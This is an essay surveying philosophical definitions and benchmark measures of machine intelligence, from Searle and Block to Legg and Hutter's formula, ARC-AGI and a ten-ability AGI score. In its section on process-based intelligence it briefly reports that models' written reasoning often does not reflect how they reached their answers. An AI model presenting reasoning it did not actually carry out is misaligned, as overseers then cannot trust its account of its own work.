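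Searle is right about that, but his own argument has a gap. Something can be true of a part of a person without being true of the person. Someone's immune system can distinguish a virus from the body's own cells, although the person can't. So the fact that the man doesn't understand Chinese doesn't prove that nothing in him does. Searle finds the idea absurd, and many readers agree, but few of us have reliable intuitions about a rulebook large enough to answer any question about any story.

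Searle's positive view, that understanding depends on physical powers like the brain's, is also hard to apply. He imagines a man who follows a program to open and close valves in an enormous network of water pipes, simulating every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity, but Searle says they lack its power to produce understanding. He leaves it to science to discover which physical processes have that power. Until someone does, we could not use a definition that requires this power to judge most machines.

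### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block designed a machine that is much simpler inside than Searle's room. He began with the behavioural definition in its strongest form, which says that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The word "capacity" covers people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid. "Whatever anyone says" means that the definition doesn't depend on whether an examiner happens to think of clever questions.

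To build the machine, programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence from one of them. The machine meets the definition because it can respond sensibly to anything for an hour. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since even a clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

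Block also gives an example that needs no imaginary technology. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second. He plays the first grandmaster's move against the second, waits for the reply, and plays that reply against the first. His moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence of his own ability, because the grandmasters are in effect playing each other.

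With these examples, Block claims only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour doesn't count as intelligence. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he says, the intelligence it showed would belong to the machine and not to them, just as ours is our own although our parents helped to produce it. He also accepts that intelligence could work differently than it does in humans. Suppose we traded goods and films with Martians for years, and then discovered that their minds processed information quite differently from ours. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to decide that they had never been intelligent.

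*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it isn't intelligent. One obvious weakness is that the machine can't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished their list. Block had already pointed out that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either. But a castaway can be told the news and then discuss it, while the machine can do so only if the programmers foresaw that news. Block stipulates that they foresaw everything.

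### How large the table would have to be

Foreseeing everything would take an impossible amount of storage. If English had only 20,000 words, the number of possible strings of 100 words would be

$$20{,}000^{100} = 2^{100} \times 10^{400} \approx 10^{430}.$$

Most strings of words are gibberish, and a machine that passes the Turing test by memorizing conversations needs only the sensible ones. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, allows for this by using estimates of how predictable English is. He puts the information in an average word at about five bits, so each extra word multiplies the number of likely conversations by $2^5 = 32$ rather than by 20,000, the number of words in the vocabulary. That still leaves about $10^{150}$ conversations of 100 words, which take only half a minute to speak, compared with roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable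 universe.

Shieber then calculates how long a conversation a memorising machine could sustain. In its simplest form, his formula is

$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta},$$

where $t$ is the time in seconds, $r$ is the radius of the machine's memory, $\alpha$ sets how much information fits into a given volume, and $\beta$ is the rate at which conversation uses up information. At 200 words a minute, $\beta$ is about 16.7 bits per second. For $\alpha$ he assumes one bit in every cube with sides of about $10^{-35}$ metres, which is far denser than any real storage. On these assumptions, a memory the size of the universe would last about 37 seconds.

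The answer is so small because each additional second multiplies the storage needed by $2^{16.7}$, or about 100,000. A universe with ten times the radius would add only 0.6 seconds. A machine the size of the universe would also be useless, since a signal would take billions of years to cross it. When Shieber requires signals to reach the stored answers during the conversation, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

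Shieber uses these limits to defend the Turing test. If a machine holds a sensible conversation for several minutes, the laws of physics rule out a complete table as the explanation, but not every unintelligent explanation. Block suggested a hybrid of smaller tables and conversational tricks, and nobody has shown that such a machine would be too big. The limits also apply only when the questioner can say anything. For an exam with 500 questions known in advance, a table of 500 answers is enough.

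Block had anticipated the objection about size. He estimated that an hour's conversation would need $10^{1500}$ strings, but replied that his machine only had to be logically possible. A definition of life would be refuted if it applied to paper clips, and a definition of intelligence fails in the same way if it applies to a lookup table. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to respond sensibly, but a weaker one to someone who offers a working definition, because a machine that can't exist will never cause a wrong verdict in practice. Block said this defence would carry some weight if anyone had given a reason to expect the behavioural definition to be fruitful in psychology, but that nobody had.

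Shieber shows that sensible conversation can be good evidence of intelligence even if intelligence consists of something else. His argument therefore doesn't affect Block's point about the concept of intelligence.

### Stage magic and known mechanisms

A language model's parameters fit on ordinary disks, so the model can't be a table of every possible conversation. Some critics of the 2026 case that AI has general intelligence still think we know enough about how the models work to call them imitations.

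Feser compares AI with stage magic. We know that David Copperfield and Penn and Teller only simulate magic, however convincing the show, because sleight of hand is not the kind of method that could produce real magic. He says that algorithms likewise are not the kind of method that could produce real intelligence, and calls this a conceptual point about the methods rather than a hypothesis to weigh against the evidence. If he is right, better algorithms and more data would only make the simulation more convincing.

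The comparison works for magic because an effect produced by ordinary means isn't magic, by definition. But most things can be produced by ordinary means and still be real, as laboratory diamonds are. To treat intelligence like magic, Feser needs a separate reason to think that computation can't produce it. The reason he offers is that algorithms respond only to the form of symbols. But a nerve cell also responds only to chemical and electrical signals, and people still understand what they read. Feser can reject this parallel because he has argued elsewhere that the human intellect is not material, but it is harder to reject for someone who thinks that people understand things with their brains.

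Vannacci argues in a letter to *Nature* that statistical prediction already explains what language models do, but he accepts that artificial general intelligence may be possible. To establish it, he says, we would need evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. No machine seems able to meet this requirement, because everything a computer does results from its mechanism and its inputs. If the known mechanism didn't account for the behaviour, that would only mean we had described the mechanism wrongly.

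The requirement also gives odd results for people, since a complete account of someone's neurons wouldn't disprove that person's intelligence. Vannacci could answer that people are a special case because we formed the concept of intelligence from them. That is a reason to be more confident that people are intelligent, but it doesn't show that a complete explanation of a machine rules out intelligence.

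Searle made a similar argument in 1980. If a robot behaved exactly like a person, he said, we would naturally suppose that it had a mind, but we would drop the supposition once we could explain its behaviour without assuming one, especially if we knew that it ran a program. The explanation matters in cases like Jones's chess because it shows that the good moves come from somebody else. But a description of the electrical currents in a calculator doesn't show that the calculator isn't multiplying.

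We can know that a language model predicts the next word without knowing how it does so. Someone who has followed all the clues in a detective story can predict the name that comes after "The murderer is", and so can someone who has read the last page. A language model could likewise work out the answer or repeat one it has already seen.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, thinks it is circular to judge language models by their language, because engineers build them to produce the kind of language that we normally treat as a sign of thought. This is a good reason to be suspicious of fluent conversation, but the argument has less force where an independent check exists. Salvaggio himself notes that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

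### Equal answers from different processes

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that identical outputs can come from quite different processes. This is surely right as a general claim. One of their examples is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, and could then do the same with new ones. Few of us would conclude that the pigeons sorted the pictures the way we do.

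Their main evidence about language models is the study of news sources. They say that models in the study often reached the same verdicts as people but without the same caution. The study supports this less well than their summary suggests.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six language models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose experts assess news sites. The models flagged 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rated unreliable, but two models also flagged about a third of those it rated reliable.

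The comparison with ordinary people was much smaller. Fifty volunteers with no training in fact-checking each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, browsed six Italian news sites and decided whether each site was reliable. A group of AI agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, followed the same steps. Among the 27 sites that both groups assessed, the agents rejected 77% of those that people had called reliable. The volunteers' verdicts bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's. Nearly all the volunteers and agents ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents gave high priority to whether a site disclosed its owners, which people mostly ignored in favour of tone and writing quality. The main text reports yes-or-no verdicts and ratings on the chosen criteria, but not how confident the volunteers or agents were or how often they withheld judgement.

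In this experiment, different criteria came with different answers, so it doesn't show that the same answers can come from different processes. The first part of the study gives better evidence. When Loru and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash only an outlet's web address, its score against the expert ratings fell from 0.86 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect. It could therefore do most of the rating task without reading the page, presumably by using what it had learned about the outlet in training. But a person who recognises a famous newspaper's address can also rate it without reading the page.

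The researchers learned this about the model's process by changing its input and watching its output. Two systems that behave alike on one test often behave differently on another, so an ordinary difference in process tends to show up in behaviour eventually. Only an imaginary machine like Block's is guaranteed to hide it. Someone who finds a difference still has to argue that it matters, because the Martians differ from us too.

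### Intelligence as attempting, failing and revising

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, try to say which differences matter. They define intelligence as the process of attempting something, failing and revising, and they treat a finished proof or painting as only a trace of that process. Language models learn mostly from traces, because people rarely publish their abandoned drafts. The definition has seven features:

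- trial and revision, which means making many attempts and improving them through failure;
- extension over time, so that later attempts build on earlier ones;
- tolerance of uncertainty, including the ability to notice that a problem is badly posed;
- feedback from the material, as when a painter responds to what is happening on the canvas;
- framing, or deciding which problems are worth working on;
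- accountability to others who can challenge the work;
- formation, which means that the work changes how the solver approaches the next problem.

Richardson and colleagues call two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also share the seven features. They consider hard equivalence, which would require the same algorithm and basic architecture, unnecessary for intelligence. The definition is not restricted to things that resemble us, because a swarm of honeybees choosing a nest site and a slime mould building a network of tubes towards food both go through a similar cycle of trial and revision.

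Applying the definition to machines means distinguishing systems that carry out its features from systems that only appear to. A model can write "let me reconsider" without reconsidering anything, and research has often found that models' written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached their answers. Richardson and colleagues assessed nine kinds of AI system from published work. They judged that all nine carry out trial and revision, at least in part, and that seven respond to feedback from the material. None fully carries out any of the other five features. In particular, every system gets its objective from a person.

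The proposed test for these features gives people and machines the same tasks and scores their whole process, using transcripts of people thinking aloud and logs of the machines' steps. One task has no single answer but is worded as if it did, to see whether the solver notices. In another, the tester adds new information halfway through to see whether the solver changes course. In a third, the tester disputes the solver's current answer to see whether the solver deals with the objection or just gives in. In the last, the solver works on a related problem in a later session, after the tester has removed any stored record of the first one.

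This proposal comes without data, and nobody has yet tested people and machines for all seven features. Richardson and colleagues cite an experiment with thirty cognitive tasks, in which measures of process could distinguish people from AI agents even on tasks where both performed equally well. The experiment suggests such measurements are feasible, but not that these seven features are the right ones.

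The last task depends heavily on its details. A person who loses a notebook still has their memory, but if a model keeps everything it has learned from earlier sessions in a file, deleting the file is more like causing amnesia. Richardson and colleagues count a lesson only if the solver itself carries it forward, not if it reads the lesson back from notes. That choice settles the old question of whether a frozen model with notes can learn, but only by stipulation.

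They also accept that, under their definition, someone who reaches a worse answer through a fuller process could score higher than someone who gets it right. A doctor who recognises a rare disease at once might then score below a colleague who tries three wrong diagnoses first. They could reply that the doctor failed and revised years earlier, in training. But then it is unclear why a model's training shouldn't count too, especially since they grant that reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial, feedback and correction, contains the same cycle.

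### Adding a condition on inner process

If a definition includes a condition on inner process, it can exclude Block's table and Jones's chess, and we can credit the intelligence behind them to the programmers and the grandmasters. No purely behavioural definition can exclude the table.

This makes the definition harder to state and to apply. Block thought his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admitted he couldn't say what this richness was. He also examined a more exact condition, based on a remark by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that a system must respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. In other words, the resources it needs must not multiply with every step of the task. If this means avoiding the explosion altogether, human brains may fail, since they may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, a cleverly compressed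 version of Block's table might pass. A computer that predicted everything you typed by calculating the path of every particle in your body would also meet the condition. Block thinks such a computer wouldn't be intelligent, but many people would disagree.

Requiring a particular kind of inner process also makes intelligence harder to detect. Anyone can question a machine, but finding out how it reaches its answers requires access to its workings or a series of carefully varied tests. A fair definition has to apply the same condition to people, whose inner processes we mostly take for granted. Block was unsure what he would say if humans turned out to work like his machine, but he thought he might have to admit that the machine was intelligent after all.

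A working definition is therefore safer if it excludes particular shortcuts, such as copying a stored answer or relaying someone else's, than if it requires a specific process. It then doesn't rule out the Martians or depend on a complete theory of how intelligence works. We can also check for these shortcuts without such a theory, by asking questions that nobody has answered before or by making Jones play only one grandmaster.

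## How a definition becomes a measurement

Ruling out stored and borrowed answers helps us decide whether a system is intelligent, but not which of two systems is more intelligent, or by how much. For that we need a number, and to get one from a definition, we have to choose tasks, decide how much each one counts, and combine the results. The definition rarely settles these choices, and they can determine which system scores higher.

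### Success across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent can be a person, a dog or a program, and an environment can be a maze, a game or anything else the agent interacts with. Environments give rewards because a tester can't assume that a machine will understand instructions, any more than a dog trainer can. The score is

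$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, written as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
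- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its results in every environment.

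The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if each number is $2k$, but with 58 if each number is $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$. Both formulas fit the first four numbers, but testers mark 10 as correct.

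*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. Preferring simple explanations is a way to cope with not knowing which environment you are in. The tester knows which environment the agent is in, so the tester needs another reason for the weights. Legg and Hutter's reason is that the weights reward agents, on average, for using Occam's razor well, but this will persuade only people who already think that using it well is a large part of intelligence.

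### Two agents and two environments

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities 3 and 5. Their weights are $2^{-3} = 0.125$ and $2^{-5} = 0.03125$. Agent A scores 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B scores 0.5 and 1.0. The totals are

$$\Upsilon(A) = 0.125 \times 0.9 + 0.03125 \times 0.2 \approx 0.119,$$
$$\Upsilon(B) = 0.125 \times 0.5 + 0.03125 \times 1.0 \approx 0.094.$$

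Agent A wins, although B has the higher unweighted average. If we swap the two environments' complexities and keep the agents' behaviour the same, B wins by 0.141 to 0.053. A beats B by 0.4 in the first environment and loses by 0.8 in the second, so A leads only if the first environment has more than twice the weight of the second, which requires the first to be more than one bit simpler.

Complexities can change like this because the length of a program depends on the language. Describing chess takes many lines in an ordinary programming language, but only one in a language with a built-in chess command. Legg and Hutter therefore measure complexity relative to a reference machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. Switching to another reference machine adds at most the length of a translating program to a complexity. An extra 100 bits hardly matters when the shortest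 description takes a million bits. But in the formula for universal intelligence the complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits can multiply an environment's weight by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines are simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how large the effect can be without that restriction. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, weighting environments the same way the score does. It therefore gets the highest possible score if both use the same reference machine.

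To make AIXI fail, Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the first action AIXI would take brings zero reward forever and any other first action brings full reward forever. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has such a short description that it carries 99% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. They also prove that for any program, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as you like.

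These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require a short translation to and from some ordinary machine, but then we would have to decide which machine is ordinary. A and B changed places after shifts of just two bits, so a reversal doesn't need a bizarre machine. The formula gives a ranking only after somebody has chosen a reference machine, just as Pittman's three abilities give a ranking only after somebody has weighted them.

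If one agent does better than another in every environment, it scores higher whatever the weights are. Legg and Hutter's own examples are less clear-cut but still plausible. They rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple learning program that only records which actions have led to reward. Deep Blue does well only at chess, which has a small weight, while the simple program can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how high people would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

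### A score that nobody can calculate

There is also no general method for calculating Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute universal intelligence, even though it is exactly defined. To be sure that a program is the shortest description of an environment, you have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish.

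Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can fully check for that either, so in practice people run a series of statistical tests. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of the definition, but it means everything we learn about real machines depends on how we approximate it.

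Legg and Hutter outline a way to approximate their measure by running the agent in many randomly generated environments and weighting the results by a version of complexity that is computable because it also accounts for running time. Legg and Veness pursued the idea in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and found it far from straightforward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats uncomputability as the main difficulty, though it takes existing approximations of AIXI as a sign that scores would rise with more computing power and data.

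### Twenty people against a simple learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave people and a program a test derived from this approach. The player moves between cells on a screen, three in the easiest exercise and nine in the hardest. Two other figures, called Good and Evil, move in a repeating pattern and leave positive or negative rewards in the cells they visit. Neutral symbols represent the figures, so the player has to work out which is which. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and moving at random earns 0 on average. The test has seven exercises and 350 moves in total, and takes a person about 20 minutes.

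Twenty staff and doctoral students from a university department averaged 0.237 and the program averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. The program was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation and adjusts the estimate after every move. Both the people and the program tended to earn less when the figures moved in more complex patterns, so the complexity measure captured some of the difficulty.

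Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that their test is probably not general enough, rather than that Q-learning is about as intelligent as a person. Their simplifications support this, since Good and Evil never react to the player. They had also chosen the program's settings by trying 400 combinations on games of this kind. The result is therefore weak evidence about the full definition of universal intelligence.

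They reached that conclusion by rejecting the number because it conflicted with what they already believed about people and Q-learning. In Carnap's terms, they required the new concept to stay similar to the old one. Anyone who does this can't also use the test to correct ordinary opinion about which systems are intelligent without independent evidence that the test is good.

### Learning new skills efficiently

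Universal intelligence depends on how well an agent performs, regardless of where its ability came from, so an agent that starts with a vast store of relevant knowledge gets full credit for it. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet objected to equating intelligence with skill in this way. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises his argument that developers can give a system skill by using enough training data, so a high benchmark score need not reflect any general ability to reason.

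Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. If two people learn Dutch in six months and only one already spoke German, the other's achievement is more impressive.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are designed so that the skills a system already has are little help. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by moving objects down as if they were falling. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The score is the percentage of puzzles it solves.

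A year ago the best competition entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in December 2026 four teams passed 85% and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. According to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the system ran without internet access.

The percentage of puzzles a system solves doesn't measure its efficiency, because it omits what the system started with. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. After about four hours of training and testing on a single processor, it had solved 76% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, matching language models many thousands of times its size. But its developers had trained it only on ARC puzzles and designed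 it around two-dimensional grids. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved about 17%. By Chollet's definition, we should discount its result for the knowledge its designers built in.

### Games without instructions

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and brings efficiency into the score. The system enters a simple game without being told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by playing. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games. For each level, the score is

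$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the system takes and $h$ is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If the person needs 10 actions and the system needs 100, the system scores 1%, not 10%. Later levels count for more, and a system gets no bonus for beating the person.

Very different performances can produce the same total score. A system that comes close to human performance on every level, finishing each with 41% more actions than the person, scores 50%, because $(1/1.41)^2 \approx 0.5$. A system that matches the person on levels carrying half the weight and fails all the others also scores 50%.

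Scores rose very quickly during 2026, but they also depended heavily on the software around the model.

| 2026 | Model | Setup | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Standard | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own settings | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
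| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Standard | 49.8% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Provider's adapter | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider's adapter | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |

In July, the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting the model keep its reasoning between moves and summarise older material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this put the model ahead of Claude Opus 5, which had been well in front. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup let a model carry forward notes that it chose to keep, so scores from different months may not be strictly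 comparable. Even with this change, GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30 points in December from an adapter that preserves its reasoning.

This is the old dispute about whether a frozen model with notes can learn, but here the answer changes a score by 30 points. It is reasonable to count memory software as part of the system, because people playing the same games remember their own reasoning. But there is good reason to limit which software is allowed. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with hand-written supporting software, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the software had evidently solved much of the familiar game themselves. Chollet's answer is to allow general settings that every customer can use and to forbid anything made for the test. That rule is sensible, but it comes from a judgement about fairness, not from the definition of intelligence.

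The score also leaves out some kinds of effort that matter to Chollet's definition. Only actions that change the state of the game count, so a model can reason at length before each move without losing points. ARC Prize partly addresses this by publishing costs, such as the $26,000 for GPT-6 Astra's run, and its *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task for the same reason. But neither the score nor the cost measures the experience a model gained in training. If its developers trained it on thousands of similar games, it may need few actions in a new game because it has already seen most of its elements.

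There is some evidence that this happens. Claude Opus 5, which came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, quadrupled the record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* also reports its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning created. On Witness, it improved much less on the previous Opus model and only tied with two competitors. It described the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games but doesn't prove it. ARC Prize credits better reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

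### Ten human abilities

Universal intelligence and ARC-AGI are both designed to avoid relying on a list of particular human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from such a list. Its psychometric definition requires AGI to equal a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory over more than a century by analysing which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together.

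Each of ten abilities contributes up to 10 points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, understanding other minds | 0 | 7 |
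| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new facts, stories and procedures | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
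| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

This uneven profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination few people would consider normal. The scores are now more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better. Some later work still relies on them, including *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which explains how the ten abilities relate to the human theory. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors or limbs. The separation isn't complete, since the speed tests include moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately.

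The theory fixes which abilities count. Aguilera Briones sees this as a strength, because people who want a particular verdict on AI can't easily change decades of psychological research. Kevin McGrew, who helped to develop the theory, is one of Hendrycks's co-authors, but he can't change the results of the tests on humans. The theory leaves open how to adapt those tests to machines, whether a model may use outside memory, how much weight each ability gets, and how to combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues also specify tasks instead of a finished set of questions, and anyone can assess a system by hand. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two assessors may give different marks.

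They weight the abilities equally to favour breadth. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories still gets nine points for its speed, though it is doubtful whether a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent. Doubling the weight of memory storage would only lower GPT-5's score from 57% to about 52%. But if we treated each ability as indispensable and multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero.

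No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 does at least as well on every ability. The weights can affect the ranking only when each system is better than the other at something. A model with excellent memory and mediocre mathematics might rank above or below GPT-5, depending on the weights.

### Do AI abilities rise and fall together?

The choice of weights would matter less if systems good at one thing were usually good at everything else. This is roughly true of people, whose scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. Psychologists call what the scores have in common the general factor, or $g$. A single weighted sum of the test scores typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences between people's scores.

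Krakauer looked for a general factor in AI models released from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, arithmetic word problems, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science. One general factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores, far more than in people.

Much of this could be progress, because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the linear trend over time, the general factor still accounted for 77%, similar to the 66% that Ilić and Gignac found in an earlier study of 591 models. But developers train models on overlapping text and try to improve the same benchmark scores, so a strong general factor doesn't have to come from a single underlying ability. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what they had measured achievement rather than intelligence.

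Krakauer argues that the general factor weakened as developers began to specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. The lower figure comes from just four models, and with so few, the first factor has to account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. Krakauer agrees that the data can't confirm a second factor. When Krakauer added models one by one to a growing sample, the general factor's share of the variation stayed above 90% on the same benchmarks.

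Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from each model's scores and finds that the remainders are mostly negatively correlated across benchmarks, with an average correlation of −0.24. This is mostly a result of arithmetic rather than a trade-off between skills. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so each model's five remainders add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own general level on one benchmark must be below it on another. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −1/4, whatever the models are like. The pairs that stay positively correlated, competition mathematics with advanced science and arithmetic with coding, are better evidence of separate skills.

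A general factor also can't reveal an ability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories, and a test on which all models score zero doesn't distinguish between them. Nineteen models could share a very strong general factor even if none of them could remember yesterday's conversation. So the general factor shows whether models tend to be good at the same things, but not whether any of them has the breadth that most people mean by general intelligence.

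### Three numbers, different rankings

Universal intelligence, the ARC-AGI scores and the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues can rank the same systems differently. Cognizant's small puzzle solver matched much larger language models on ARC-AGI-1, but it would be far behind them on the AGI score because it can't read a paragraph or answer a history question. Its universal intelligence would probably be low too, for the same reason as Deep Blue's. Q-learning did about as well as people in the 2011 game, but it would get close to zero on the AGI score, which is designed so that a well-educated adult should do very well.

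These disagreements need not be mistakes. The AGI score gives a model credit for a wide range of knowledge and skills, however much training they took. ARC-AGI-3 gives credit for needing few actions in a new game, but not for knowing history. Someone choosing a system to answer customers' questions would care more about the AGI score, while someone sending a robot to explore an unfamiliar cave should care more about efficient learning.

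The method doesn't show that GPT-5 is twice as intelligent as GPT-4, even though its score of 57% is more than twice GPT-4's 27%. It also doesn't show that a point for speed is worth the same as a point for reasoning. And a score of 57% doesn't mean that developers have done 57% of the work, since the remaining points may be much harder to get.

ARC-AGI-3 and the AGI score are also capped at a human standard. Two systems that score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 are tied, even if one needs half as many moves as the other. Universal intelligence has no such cap and could distinguish between them, but no one can calculate it.

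## Detecting intelligence by questions and tests

A test score is only evidence of intelligence, and it can mislead. An unintelligent system can pass, which is a false positive, and an intelligent one can fail, which is a false negative. Making the test harder usually reduces false positives but increases false negatives, just as a less sensitive smoke alarm goes off less often for burnt toast but misses more fires.

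### Turing's game

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test for machine intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think, but refused to answer by looking at how people normally use the words "machine" and "think", which he said would leave the answer to something like a Gallup poll.

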